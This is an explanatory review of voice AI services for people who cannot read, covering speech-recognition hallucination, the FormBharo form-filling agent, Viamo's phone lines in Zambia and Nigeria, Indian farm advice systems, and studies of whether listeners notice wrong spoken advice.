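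For *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators marked the invented words in transcripts of company conference calls from seven recognisers, four of them versions of Whisper and three from Nvidia. All seven invented text, in 21% to 44% of the recordings. These rates are much higher than normal because the researchers had picked the recordings on which the systems disagreed most. The invented phrases were usually short. "Okay" and "thank you" turned up for every system, and "yes" for all but one. If a phone service has just asked a yes-or-no question, it would take an invented "yes" as the caller's answer.

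Whisper is still widely used, with about 4.6 million downloads a month of its large-v3 version, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026). That version wrote words for 26 of 42 clips of empty-room noise. A version that a Malaysian group had trained to stay quiet wrote words for only seven, but it also missed real speech, recovering 41% of the short phrases in test clips, compared with 70% for large-v3. Zolkepli trained Whisper on both silence and spoken examples of the phrases it tends to invent. The best resulting version wrote words for one of the 42 clips and recovered 83% of the phrases, but it still wrote words for about half of the clips of music and other sounds without a voice.

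Newer recognisers vary in how often they invent text when there is no speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper about whispered speech rather than OpenAI's Whisper, reports that Qwen3-ASR wrote text for 25% of files that contained only noise, compared with 4.5% for the paper's own system. In *MECAT* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified two silent clips as containing no speech, while a version of Qwen2.5-Omni transcribed one of them as "I'm gonna be a daddy". Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, reports that OpenAI's transcription model of December 2025 invented about 90% less than an earlier Whisper model in the company's own test with noise and silence.

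Pauses still cause recognition errors. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) inserted three to five bursts of noise, each under half a second long, into recordings and tested seven current systems on them. The average error rate rose from 19.9% to 87.6% for English conversation, but only from 4.1% to 6.7% for English read aloud. A caller who hesitates over a phone number beside a busy road would produce similar noisy pauses, though the study did not cover Indian languages.

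OpenAI will close its hosted versions of Whisper and the GPT-4o transcription models on 26 February 2027, according to its *Speech to text*. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) advises developers to test the replacements separately on names, numbers, phone audio and short utterances. Developers can give the new models a list of expected words, such as medicine names, but the guide warns them to check that the model doesn't insert a listed word that nobody said. A list of districts could cause the same error.

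### FormBharo, a phone agent that fills in a form

Most social benefits in India start with a form, and many people who need the benefits can't read it. *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) describes a phone agent that asks the questions aloud and fills in the form from the answers. The name means "fill the form" in Hindi. The researchers, from Artpark at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, are piloting the agent in rural Maharashtra with ARMMAN, a charity that runs phone services for pregnant women and new mothers.

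Health workers currently do much of this enrolment in person. For ARMMAN's *mMitra*, a free service that sends recorded health messages by phone, they register each woman at her first clinic check-up. Dalmia and colleagues want to spare health workers this task, which takes time from their other duties. With FormBharo, a woman calls a number and answers questions in her own words.

The form has 12 fields, but a caller gets only eight to eleven questions, depending on her answers. Every caller gives her name, district and clinic and says whether she is pregnant. A pregnant woman then gives the month of pregnancy, and a new mother gives her child's name and date of birth. The remaining questions are about phone numbers and the last four digits of the caller's Aadhaar (national ID) number.

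When the caller stops speaking, a speech recogniser transcribes what she said. A language model reads the transcript and the conversation so far and picks out every answer it can find, so a woman who gives her name and district together isn't asked for the district again. A program with fixed rules then checks each answer, stores it and chooses the next question. A second language model phrases that question, and a synthetic voice speaks it slightly more slowly than normal.

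The rules can reject an impossible answer, but not one that is possible but wrong. The errors in the last column are invented examples.

| Type of answer | What the rules can check | An error that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | It has ten digits | One digit is wrong |
| Child's date of birth | It is in the past | 15 April becomes 5 April |
| Name | It has a minimum length | Sunita becomes Savita |
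| Pregnant or not | It is yes or no | "No" becomes "yes" |

If an answer fails the check, the agent asks again, up to a limit. After that, it skips some questions, such as the caller's name and phone numbers. For others, including the district and the month of pregnancy, it ends the call and marks the form incomplete. A woman whose accent the recogniser can't handle may therefore be unable to enrol by phone.

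### How the researchers tested it

Dalmia and colleagues built their test around five invented women, so that no real caller's details would become public. They used GPT-5.5 to write each woman's answer to every question. They deliberately chose names that are hard to recognise and districts outside the pilot area.

Five women aged 18 to 35, all native Hindi speakers from Uttar Pradesh or Maharashtra, together made 380 recordings of the answers. They recorded each answer four times: in good conditions, with background noise, with a change in the distance to the microphone, and at an unusually fast or slow pace.

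The researchers then joined the recordings into calls. Each of the five invented women could take 48 routes through the form, depending on whether she was pregnant, which phone numbers she used and what she could remember. With four recording conditions, this made 960 calls. They tried five recognisers and 11 language models, first separately and then in combination.

### Why word error rate misleads here

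All five recognisers did badly on word error rate, the usual measure, with rates from 83% to 101%. The agent still filled in most of the fields correctly using transcripts from the three recognisers that the team tested further.

Word error rate compares spellings, so it can count a correct transcription as wrong. For example, a recogniser may correctly write a caller's phone number as 9876543210. If the reference transcript spells out the ten digits as words, the measure counts one word replaced and nine missing, an error rate of 100%. Writing "Laxmi" for "Lakshmi" also counts as an error. Rates close to 100% probably mean that the systems often wrote the right words in a different script or form from the reference transcript.

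The researchers therefore also had a language model discard the differences that didn't change the meaning or that sounded nearly the same. The error rates fell to between 5.5% and 12.7%. Nova-3 had the lowest word error rate of the five recognisers but the second-highest error rate on the new measure. Of the three recognisers that went on to the full test, it also led to the least accurate forms.

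The new measure has a weakness too, because it forgives words that sound alike. Two villages with similar names are still different places.

### From clean transcripts to real speech

Given perfect transcripts, the median language model of the 11 got 99.4% of the form's fields right. When the three speech recognisers transcribed real recordings, the median fell to 91.8% with Scribe v2, 90.7% with Saaras v3 and 85.5% with Nova-3. The table gives the percentage of fields that five of the models got right.

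| Language model | Perfect transcripts | Scribe v2 | Saaras v3 | Nova-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 98.9 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 86.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.7 | 93.0 | 91.6 | 84.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100.0 | 92.5 | 90.7 | 87.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 84.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 99.6 | 58.7 | 90.9 | 86.1 |

GLM-5.1 lost 41 points with Scribe v2 but only nine with Saaras v3, so the failure came from that pairing. The researchers don't explain why it happened. Testing the model on clean text or with another recogniser would not have revealed the problem.

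The rules repaired some of the language models' mistakes. With perfect transcripts, Gemini 3 Flash handled only 96% of single answers correctly but still completed every form perfectly. Its mistakes were all numbers returned as text, which the program converted. Such repairs let a developer use a cheaper model, but they can't restore a digit that the recogniser got wrong.

The models also had higher accuracy when the researchers scored each answer separately. With Scribe v2, the median model handled 97.3% of single answers correctly, compared with 91.8% of fields in finished forms. Dalmia and colleagues attribute the gap to errors that accumulate over a call.

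The way the researchers counted single answers probably explains part of it too. They removed duplicate tests, so the question about a woman's name, which comes first and is the same in all 48 versions of her call, counts only once. By the last question, about the Aadhaar digits, the conversation is different in every version, so that question counts 48 times. Working through the branches gives 94 tests for each woman in each recording condition, which matches the paper's total of 1,880. Just over half of the 94 are about the Aadhaar digits, and only three are about her name, district and clinic, which include the answers the researchers made hard on purpose. Those three make up about a third of the answers in a finished form, so the high score for single answers shows little about how well the agent captures names.

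If errors were independent, an agent with 92% accuracy on each field would get every field right on only about 43% of ten-field forms. To get nine forms in ten entirely right, it would need about 99% accuracy on each field.

The researchers report only the share of correct fields. The share of forms with no errors is probably higher than it would be if errors were independent, because a noisy line can cause several errors in one call without affecting other calls.

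For the pilot, the team wanted the model that reads the answers to respond within five seconds at least 95% of the time. This ruled out Gemini Pro, the most accurate model when paired with Scribe v2. The team chose Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was half a point less accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but faster and less than half the price.

### How a caller could learn of an error

If a woman gives her WhatsApp number and the agent stores one wrong digit, the number still has ten digits, so it passes the check. The agent says "theek hai" ("all right") and asks the next question, just as it would if the number were correct. The language model writes this acknowledgement while it is still picking out her answer, so she can hear it before the rules have checked anything.

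The agent is also designed not to repeat the caller's answers. In the test, a reply failed if it read her name, number or date back to her as confirmation. Dalmia and colleagues don't give a reason for this rule, but repeating every answer would make the call longer. The rule removes the easiest way for someone who can't read to check for errors.

She may still notice some errors from the next question. If she says she is pregnant and the agent records that she isn't, it will ask for her child's name. But if she says the clinic has a different number for her and the agent records the opposite, it will skip the question about that number, and she won't know it was skipped. Wrong names, dates and digits don't affect the next question. She might discover a wrong WhatsApp number weeks later when no messages arrive, and a stranger might meanwhile receive messages about her pregnancy.

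Reading the number back to the caller would catch many of these errors, but it can fail because she has to remember the number, notice the wrong digit and make herself understood when she objects. In an invented example, the agent stores 80 of 1,000 phone numbers wrongly, callers notice 80% of the errors, and the recogniser correctly recognises 95% of their replies. The read-back would catch about 61 of the 80 errors and miss 19. It would also make 46 callers repeat a number that was already right, because the recogniser had recognised their "yes" as "no".

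The agent could limit read-back to phone numbers and dates, where a wrong digit does the most damage and the caller has few other clues. It could also let her key in a number, which avoids speech recognition. Many people who can't read know the numerals on a phone. Dalmia and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which Indian farmers preferred pressing keys to poor speech recognition, and a 2009 experiment in which people with little schooling completed more tasks with a well-designed speech system than with keys. Neither study tested speech for names combined with keys for numbers.

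ARMMAN's *Q3 2025 2026 Impact Report* (2026) describes pilot projects for women who don't own a phone or who depend on somebody else for access to one. If such a woman enrols on a borrowed phone, she may not know its number by heart, and then reading the number back to her won't help.

### Limits of the test and the pilot

Real calls will be messier than the recordings, in which women read out complete, correct answers. Real callers change their minds, answer only part of a question or correct themselves. The test can't show whether the agent would change the form if a caller noticed a mistake and said "no, I said five months". It also never combined two difficulties, such as a noisy room and a distant microphone.

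The agent treats 0.6 seconds of silence as the end of an answer. If the caller then starts speaking again, the agent stops its reply and listens. The test used one complete recording for each answer, so it doesn't show what happens when a caller pauses partway through a phone number.

The test recordings probably also sounded better than a phone call, because they have 16,000 samples a second and the phone company's link to the live agent carries half as many. When Tay and colleagues converted English speech to a similar standard phone format, the error rate rose from 4.1% to 10.4% for read speech but hardly changed for conversation. However, the difficult names and districts may have made the test harder than an ordinary call in Maharashtra.

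The test covered only Hindi, with five speakers from two states. Maharashtra's main language is Marathi, and the researchers note that their intended users speak more than one language. They also didn't assess whether callers could understand the synthetic voice.

Health workers and mothers have tried the agent and given feedback, but Dalmia and colleagues report no results from the pilot, such as how many callers finished the form, how many the agent cut off, or how many records were correct. They warn that a wrong entry could delay or deny a woman's access to care, and that a large-scale service would need a way to confirm or correct answers. ARMMAN could measure the errors by having a health worker ask some of the women the same questions in person and comparing the two forms.

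## An AI phone line in Zambia

Ask Viamo Anything, a phone line that opened in Zambia in May 2023, answers callers' questions in a synthetic voice, whereas FormBharo asks callers the questions. Callers can ask whatever they like, such as how to protect maize from pests or where to get an HIV test. They need only a basic phone, with no internet connection. A caller who gets a wrong answer may act on it, for example by spraying too much pesticide, and on a basic phone she has no text or source to check afterwards.

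Viamo, a social enterprise that provides information by phone in about 25 countries, runs the line. The fullest account of the line is Deshpande's (2025) *Voice-First Generative AI for Impact*, a case study for the GSMA, which represents mobile network operators.

### From keypad menus to open questions

Viamo had offered recorded information in Zambia since 2015. Customers of the mobile network MTN dial 667, which is free for the first ten calls each month, and press keys to move through spoken menus. They can hear the news, a drama, or a message about farming, health or mobile money. Viamo develops the messages with its clients, mainly governments, charities and aid agencies, and translates them into local languages. Government agencies approve the messages before callers hear them. Three million people made 26.6 million calls to the service between 2015 and 2024.

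The menus can't help someone whose question has no recorded answer. One caller to the AI line asked whether to change the grass bedding of ducks, goats and rabbits every week or so. On the old service, that caller could only have picked the farming menu and hoped that a message mentioned bedding.

A caller who selects Ask Viamo Anything from the 667 menu hears a short explanation and some example questions, then speaks. The line uses the usual chain of speech recognition, language model (OpenAI's ChatGPT) and synthetic voice. The answer takes three seconds on average, and the caller can then ask a follow-up question. Even regular 667 callers were unsure what to do at first, and many submitted "empty" questions until Viamo added the examples.

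Nobody checks ChatGPT's answers before callers hear them, as was done with the recordings. A mistake in a recording was the same for every caller, so a nurse or farm adviser who dialled 667 could notice it and Viamo could replace the recording. ChatGPT composes a new answer for each caller and may make the mistake in only some of them. Deshpande acknowledges that Viamo doesn't fully control the quality of the answers and that callers, especially younger ones, may hear something unsafe. In one breakdown of daily users, 37% gave their age as under 18.

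Viamo blocks some questions, including ones that involve violence, hatred or discrimination. The filter screens questions by subject, so it can't catch wrong answers. It might also block people with good reasons to ask. Gender-based violence accounted for 24% of the most popular recorded messages, and Deshpande doesn't say whether a woman who asks the AI line about a violent husband gets an answer.

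### What the rise in calls measures

The case study's main result is that people who used the AI line made an average of 25 calls to 667 in the 20 weeks after the launch, up from 5 in the 20 weeks before it, and heard 40 messages, up from 9. Messages per call fell slightly, from 1.8 to 1.6.

Viamo limited the pilot to people who preferred English and were already frequent, engaged callers to 667, rather than choosing callers at random. It then advertised the new feature to them by text message, which might have brought in extra calls whatever the feature was. People who happened to call often in those months also had more chances to try the AI, so they may make up a large share of the "users" in the average. Without a similar group of callers who didn't get the feature, nobody can say how much of the increase the feature caused.

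Even a perfect comparison of calls would measure only how much people used the service. A farmer who rings back three times because the first answer made no sense adds three calls, and a wrong pesticide dose still counts as an answer. Deshpande treats the increase as a sign of potential value and lists measuring the service's impact as future work, including comparisons between 667 callers who use the AI line and those who don't.

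Other reports omit some of this caution. Viamo's *GSMA Report on AVA* states that users of the AI line "engaged 4x more than traditional automated telephone technology users", which sounds like a comparison between two groups of people. Global Innovation Fund's *From beans to cholera* cites a 300% increase in engagement as evidence that an investment in the service is paying off.

Viamo supplied the usage data for the GSMA's case study and worked closely with the GSMA on it, though Viamo's *CEO's Annual Letter* presents the work as independent research. According to GSMA's *Viamo Pakistan*, the GSMA had also given Viamo a grant in November 2024, four months before publishing the case study, to build a similar line for disaster advice. The figures may still be right, but nobody without a stake in the Zambian line has evaluated it.

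### Trust, errors and review

The GSMA interviewed some of the line's users in Zambia, though Deshpande doesn't say how many. Several called the information trustworthy. They also preferred to ask the AI rather than people they knew, whose answers varied from person to person, and they could ask it embarrassing health questions without anyone finding out. But interviews, like the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, can't reveal mistakes that the respondents didn't notice.

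People who share a phone with their family felt safe because nobody could connect their number to a particular question. Yet in describing a typical call, Deshpande writes that Viamo uses the data to build a profile of the caller for later calls. Both may be true if Viamo keeps the profile private, but callers may not know that it exists.

Between May 2023 and January 2025, about 36,000 people asked the line roughly 614,000 questions. 95% of the questions received a response, leaving about 30,000 without one. Viamo's *AI for All* reports that 453 of 489 questions (93%) got a "valid" answer in the first two weeks. Viamo's *Speaking volumes* gives a figure of 97.2% for questions related to the UN's development goals.

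These figures count the answers given, whether or not they were correct. If the recogniser transcribes "beans" as "peas" and ChatGPT explains how to plant peas, the question still counts as answered. Viamo could measure accuracy by having nurses, teachers and farm advisers listen to a random sample of questions and mark the replies, much as the Cornell team did with photographs. Marking 400 calls would be enough to estimate the share of wrong answers to within about five percentage points.

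Viamo told Okeke (2025), in *Viamo launches offline AI assistant for basic phones*, that it checks responses daily, taking extra care with mental health, sexuality and religion, and that the assistant makes clear it isn't a person. Callers in Zambia asked an average of about 1,000 questions a day in the period above, so checking every answer would be a lot of work, and Viamo hasn't published the share it checks. A reviewer who finds a dangerous answer the next day can improve the system, but the caller has already heard it and won't learn that it was wrong unless someone calls her back.

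Since the pilot, Viamo has added other safeguards. Deshpande lists automatic filters, tools for detecting hallucination, and follow-up questions that the assistant asks to understand the caller's situation. For some services, Viamo restricts answers to material from partner organisations. Viamo's *Voice AI at population scale* also lists consent, tests of language quality, human review and ways to transfer a caller to a person. But it says the right safeguards depend on each service's purpose, risk and country, so the list gives options for clients and doesn't show which ones protect callers in Zambia. Viamo has published no test of how many wrong answers these measures stop.

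### The language limit

The pilot worked only in English. English is Zambia's official language, and many people learn it at school, but it is the first language of only about 2% of the population. Viamo chose Zambia partly because many 667 callers spoke English and its speech software worked in English.

This limit especially affects people who can't read, because those who never went to school have had fewer chances to learn either reading or English. The pilot therefore probably reached few of them. Many of the people the GSMA interviewed used the line for school or work, or planned to, and about 78% of daily users were under 25. Deshpande gives no figures on literacy. The pilot shows that people with basic phones will talk to an AI, but it provides little evidence about callers who can't read. A Zambian who can't read and speaks only Bemba could use the recorded messages if they were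 available in Bemba, but not the new service.

Viamo opened the AI line to all 667 callers in November 2024, still in English. It has since started similar lines elsewhere, including in French in the Democratic Republic of Congo and in Urdu in Pakistan. Okeke also mentions Hindi and Swahili. Viamo doesn't appear to have announced a version in Bemba or Nyanja, two of Zambia's most widely spoken languages.

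The technology for those languages is improving. A language project listed by Microsoft will collect material from community media in Bemba, Nyanja and five other African languages. *Intron launches voice AI for Africa* announces speech software that Intron says covers Bemba. As in India, the same recogniser may make far more errors in one language than in another, so Viamo would need to test the recogniser on phone calls from the villages it wants to serve before offering medical answers in Bemba.

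### A trial with health workers in Nigeria

A related service in Nigeria is undergoing a more demanding test. Community health extension workers provide much of the basic health care in rural Nigeria. They have limited medical training but diagnose and treat patients, often far from a doctor. Many have no smartphone or internet access. The Community Health Extension Worker Assistant (CHEWA) lets them call a free number, describe a problem and hear advice from an AI.

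PATH, a global health non-profit, is running the trial with Viamo and several research organisations. According to its *CHEWA* (2025), an earlier study in southern Nigeria found that these workers did well when they could consult a doctor by phone. Doctors are scarce, so PATH wants to know whether an AI could do the same job. The trial examines the workers' decisions and their patients' safety, and the researchers hope for better patient outcomes and fewer unnecessary referrals.

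One hundred workers in Kano and Oyo states are taking part, according to PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025). Patient recruitment began on 26 June 2025 and was due to continue until the service had handled about 3,000 visits. Medical experts read transcripts of the workers' calls on the same day, normally within the hour, and compare the advice with Nigeria's national guidelines. If they find a dangerous answer, an expert phones the worker with the correct information, and the team tries to reach the patient to change the treatment.

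This design gives the researchers a count of unsafe answers, which the Zambian pilot never produced. But it could miss rare dangers. If the experts found no dangerous advice in 3,000 visits, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, and a national service would handle far more visits. The experts' call-backs also protect patients in the trial better than the AI alone would. If the patients do well, it will be partly because of the experts, and a cheaper service without them might be less safe.

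PATH doesn't appear to have published any results as of early December 2026, but another study in Kano suggests how to interpret them. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026) tested written AI advice for the same type of health worker at two outpatient clinics. A worker drafted a care plan for each patient, received comments from a language model, and could revise the plan. Doctors at the clinic then examined and treated the same patients without knowing which plans had come from AI advice. The researchers also used laboratory tests for common conditions.

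The workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. University doctors, who read only a sample of the notes, rated the plans with AI advice more highly. But the doctors who had seen the patients found little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment.

The researchers point out that someone reading a record can judge whether it makes sense but can't see what the health worker missed. Suppose a worker doesn't notice that a feverish child has a stiff neck, a possible sign of meningitis. The AI may suggest a good treatment for an ordinary fever, and the notes will look better than before even though the child gets the wrong care. PATH's experts have the same problem because they work from transcripts. They can catch advice that breaks the guidelines, but not advice that fits a wrong description of the patient. Callers' satisfaction in Zambia is also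 weak evidence that the answers are good, since the health workers in the Kano study were satisfied too.

### Farm advice lines in India

Indian services for farmers try to prevent errors by controlling which sources the AI uses. Amul, a large dairy cooperative, launched an AI assistant called Sarlaben in February 2026. Farmers phone or use an app, ask a question in Gujarati and hear advice on cattle health, breeding and fodder. The EkStep Foundation, an Indian non-profit that helped to build it, says that the advice is based on five decades of Amul's data and that most of the farmers are women.

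EkStep also says that Sarlaben "serves 3.6 million dairy farmers across 18,600 villages". It gives no count of actual callers, so this is probably the number who could call. It also does not publish the accuracy of the advice or its effect on the animals. Answers "based on" Amul's data may not come only from that data, since a model can mix the cooperative's records with what it learned in training.

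The company Farm Vaidya set a stricter rule for its phone service in Telugu, a language of south-east India. Babu and Ramadugo, in *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services*, describe the project for the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), its technical adviser. One of them is Farm Vaidya's chief executive, so this too is partly the operator's account.

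Farm Vaidya uses retrieval-augmented generation to restrict the system to advice from universities and the government. When a farmer asks about a pest, the software searches a collection of approved documents for relevant passages. It gives the language model the question and those passages, with an instruction to answer from them. The developers can then trace an answer to its source and remove outdated advice from the collection.

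The advice can still be wrong for several reasons. The speech recogniser may misidentify the crop, so that the software fetches correct advice about a different one. The open-source recognisers that Farm Vaidya tried got at least half the words wrong, and many farmers used local names for pests that were not in any dataset. Staff went from village to village and collected more than 5,000 such terms. The model can also misstate a number from the right passage, or give someone with seedlings the dose for a mature plant.

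Babu and Ramadugo report that the system sometimes gave wrong doses, left out part of an answer or didn't ask a necessary question. They don't say how often this happened, or whether it was before or after the company restricted its sources. The developers responded by instructing the model to ask about the farmer's situation first, as a crop scientist would. They also wrote more than 5,000 test questions on over 100 crops to compare language models, but the article gives no scores.

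Farmers then used the service for more than 5,000 minutes in field trials in Telugu and Tamil. Like the call figures from Zambia, this measures use, but the account of what failed is more informative than most companies' descriptions. It also fits poorly with EkStep's assurance that the technology works and that projects stall mainly because organisations don't know what others have already built. Farm Vaidya needed months of fieldwork and several failed attempts before its service could understand farmers.

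### Curated and open-ended answers

The recordings, the Zambian pilot and Farm Vaidya's service put the expert's check in different places.

| | 667 recordings | Ask Viamo Anything in the pilot | Farm Vaidya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covered | Those on the menu | Almost any, except on blocked subjects | Farming questions that its sources cover |
| What experts check beforehand | The message itself | Not the answer, which ChatGPT writes during the call | The source documents, but not the wording of the answer |
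| Typical failure | No message on the subject | A plausible answer that no source supports | Good advice for the wrong crop or situation |

In the annual letter, Viamo's chief executive argues that donors, policymakers and organisations such as Viamo decided for decades what poor people could learn about, and that an AI that answers any question gives that choice to the caller. The pilot provides some support for this. Callers asked about religion, technology and sport as well as health, and some raised subjects they wouldn't discuss with people they knew. Someone compiling a list of approved topics might have overlooked these subjects or thought them too sensitive.

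The argument is weaker where a wrong answer can harm someone. A caller who hears the wrong interval between contraceptive injections, for example, could become pregnant. Viamo now restricts the sources it uses for some subjects. Viamo's *HerAI* (2025) proposes a family-planning line in Malawi that would answer in Chichewa using only material that experts have reviewed. The Pakistani disaster line follows the disaster authorities' official curricula, and Jhpiego, a health non-profit, is working with Viamo on a health hotline in Mozambique.

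A single line could also combine the two methods, answering from approved material when there is some and otherwise warning the caller that the answer hasn't come from an approved source. On a basic phone, the assistant would have to speak that warning at the start of the answer, since the caller can't look up a reference. Callers would then know which answers to check with a nurse or farm adviser. The published descriptions of these services don't mention telling callers where an answer came from.

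A randomised trial in Tanzania is comparing recorded lessons with open-ended AI. Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana (2026) registered the study, *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed*, in June. They divided 3,000 people who ran or wanted to start a small business into four equal groups. One got five recorded lessons about loans and mobile payments, another got Ask Viamo Anything in Swahili, a third got both, and a control group got neither. After six months, interviewers phone participants who agreed to a follow-up, aiming for 1,200 interviews, and ask about borrowing, confidence in running a business and facts such as the usual fee on a merchant loan.

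The researchers expect the lessons to improve knowledge more, and the AI to do more for confidence in solving problems and access to advice. If they are right, the AI could leave some people more willing to borrow without a better understanding of the cost. The researchers will look for this by also recording whether people have fallen behind on their loans. The knowledge test favours the lessons because it covers the same subjects, while people with the AI could ask about anything.

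*Bridging the AI Divide*, from the Bangladeshi research institute BIGD, describes a second trial that the same researchers and a colleague are running with 3,750 women in Tanzania. It tests whether messages about health or about earning money persuade more women to try the line, and whether inviting friends helps it spread. The researchers have not published results from either trial. Viamo is a partner in both, but academic researchers designed them and each has a control group, which the Zambian pilot lacked. The registered outcomes of the business trial don't include the accuracy of the AI's answers, so it may show whether the service helped people without showing how often it misinformed them.

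## Whether listeners notice wrong advice

No published study appears to have given wrong spoken advice to people who cannot read and tested whether they notice. Field tests in India show how much people with little schooling trust a spoken answer, but the researchers did not deliberately include errors. Participants in the experiments that did include deliberate errors could read.

### Potato advice by ear

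FarmChat, which Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2018) built before large language models, was a phone app that gave spoken answers in Hindi to questions about growing potatoes. It worked out what the farmer wanted, asked a follow-up question if necessary and fetched advice that two local farming experts had supplied. If a farmer reported black spots on the leaves, for example, the app asked about the recent weather and then named a treatment.

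Thirty-four farmers from villages near Ranchi, in eastern India, tried two versions of an assistant in random order. The audio-only version had one button for speaking and one for replaying the last answer. The other version also showed the conversation as chat bubbles, with some pictures, and read a bubble aloud when the farmer tapped it.

| Farmers | Preferred audio only | Preferred audio and text |
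|---|---|---|
| Could not read (11) | 11 | 0 |
| Could read but not write (9) | 5 | 4 |
| Could read and write (14) | 2 | 12 |

Farmers who read well liked being able to find the name and quantity of a medicine without replaying the whole answer. Those who couldn't read lost track of which bubbles they had already heard, and some found a screen full of text frightening. Text didn't always help the readers with doses, because 11 of the 23 couldn't read Hindi numerals, which are less common in India than English digits.

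The farmers rated their trust in the answers at 4.8 out of 5, but the study's conditions made the answers easy to trust. The experts had supplied the advice, and a worker from a local charity was present. A researcher also corrected speech recognition and translation errors in 36% of spoken inputs before the app processed them, and in 73% of those from four farmers who couldn't read and mixed Hindi with Khortha, the local language. The average includes only each farmer's rating of the version they preferred. Jain and colleagues didn't include any deliberately wrong answers, so the score doesn't measure whether the farmers would have noticed one.

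Like blind users checking an answer, some farmers compared the advice with what they already knew. One had used a recommended product successfully on wheat and concluded that the app must be right about potatoes. His experience was a reasonable check of the product but not of the dose. Another heard that he should stop watering a week before the harvest and objected that this wouldn't work on his rocky land.

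Farmers who couldn't read replayed an answer 2.2 times on average, and the others 0.7 times. The answers that people replayed most contained a medicine's name and quantity. Replaying helps a listener remember the dose but doesn't show whether it is right. Six farmers asked the researcher to write the details down. A service could send each answer as a text message, which a caller who can't read could show to a nurse or farm adviser.

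### Quick answers and friendly voices

A newer Indian study used a language model but also did not test whether users noticed wrong answers. *First Impressions from Comparing Form-Based and Conversational Interfaces for Public Service Access* (Chaitra C R, Voora and colleagues, 2025) compared Prabodhini, the researchers' own voice assistant for finding welfare schemes, with myScheme, a form-based government app. The participants were 15 low-income cleaners, guards and other workers at a university, three of whom had no formal education.

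All 15 participants got a list of schemes from Prabodhini, in 49 seconds on average. Only nine managed it with myScheme, because the app didn't support Telugu. Those nine averaged 118 seconds with myScheme and about 44 seconds with Prabodhini. Fourteen participants said they could use Prabodhini more confidently.

The researchers stopped timing when a list of schemes appeared and didn't measure whether those schemes were right for the person, so a fast but wrong list would have counted as a success. If an assistant wrongly tells a worker that she qualifies for a pension, she may not find out until she has lost a day's pay applying for it.

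People with low literacy seem to notice when an assistant misunderstands them. Aribandi, Agrawal and Chakraborty (2021), in *Evaluating Trust in the Context of Conversational Information Systems for new users*, had five people with low literacy try four versions of a Hindi farming assistant. They liked the two versions that had a cartoon face and greeted them by name, but they gave any version a low trust rating whenever it failed to understand a question. A wrong dose for the right crop would be harder to notice. The study was a small pilot without planted errors, so it can't show how people would respond to one.

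### Wrong advice for health workers

Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, planted errors in chatbot answers. In August 2024 they showed the answers to 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, in north-west India. These workers, known as ASHAs, are local women who advise families on pregnancy, newborn babies and vaccination. The 61 had done the job for 15 years on average, and none had used a chatbot based on a language model.

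The answers came from four invented chatbots. One was neutral, one described what most ASHAs in the area did, one was a "friend" who told stories about individual ASHAs, and one spoke for the health department. Each question had a right and a wrong answer, and all four chatbots gave the same medical content in each version. For example, if a family refuses a hospital birth that the mother wants, an ASHA should keep counselling them. In the wrong version, the friend said an ASHA at the local clinic had stopped counselling, and the health department chatbot said its guidelines were not to insist.

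Each woman said whether she would follow each of four answers. Two answered routine questions, such as when to give a vaccine, and two were about situations where the official advice was hard to follow. Wadhwa and colleagues define overreliance as the percentage of wrong answers that people would follow. They calculate "calibrated trust" by subtracting overreliance from the percentage of right answers that people would follow, so someone who follows all the right advice and none of the wrong advice scores 100 points.

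The paper gives percentages, and the counts in the table are worked out from them.

| Chatbot | Wrong advice accepted, routine | Wrong advice accepted, difficult | Right advice accepted, routine | Right advice accepted, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10 of 18 (56%) | 8 of 15 (53%) | 9 of 11 (82%) | 12 of 14 (86%) |
| Most ASHAs | 8 of 14 (57%) | 12 of 15 (80%) | 13 of 15 (87%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
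| Friend | 18 of 20 (90%) | 16 of 16 (100%) | 9 of 12 (75%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Health department | 1 of 11 (9%) | 1 of 14 (7%) | 19 of 21 (90%) | 16 of 18 (89%) |

On routine questions, the women's calibrated trust was 81 points for the health department and minus 15 for the friend, meaning they followed the friend's wrong advice more often than its right advice. Even with the neutral chatbot, they accepted more than half of the wrong answers to questions their training covered.

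The 9% figure comes from one answer out of 11. Chance alone could put the true rate as high as about 41% and the friend's rate as low as 68%, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain. The researchers drew the questions at random from two sets of five and didn't balance them perfectly across the chatbots, so some chatbots may have had errors that were easier to notice. The paper also reports regression results for routine and difficult questions that are identical to the last digit, which suggests that one set is a mistake or that both come from the same analysis.

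In interviews, the women said that the friend's tone made it easy to agree quickly. In that tone, the chatbot told one of them that a child who missed the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months shouldn't have it later. She had never heard of this rule, but the chatbot said another ASHA at her clinic had given the same advice, so she assumed it was a recent change. Another woman said of the health department's formal tone, "I slowed down and compared. That's how I saw the mistake."

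Tone may not be the whole explanation. A false claim about official guidelines contradicts something the women had learned in training. A story about a colleague who stopped counselling a family could be true even though it is bad advice, so they had less to contradict. An experiment that kept the claim the same and changed only the tone could separate the two effects.

The women liked the friend persona best. It won 53 of its 61 comparisons with other chatbots, and the health department persona won 11. The women were also most likely to follow the friend's mistakes, so a developer who chose a persona based on users' preferences would have picked the friend.

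Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found a similar effect of friendliness in people who could look things up. They gave 199 online participants six quiz questions and a chatbot that answered wrongly half the time. Participants agreed with the wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm style. Some never consulted another source, and whether participants checked depended more on how much they already trusted chatbots than on the answer. An assistant that made checking easier for people who can't read would therefore help only those who thought to check.

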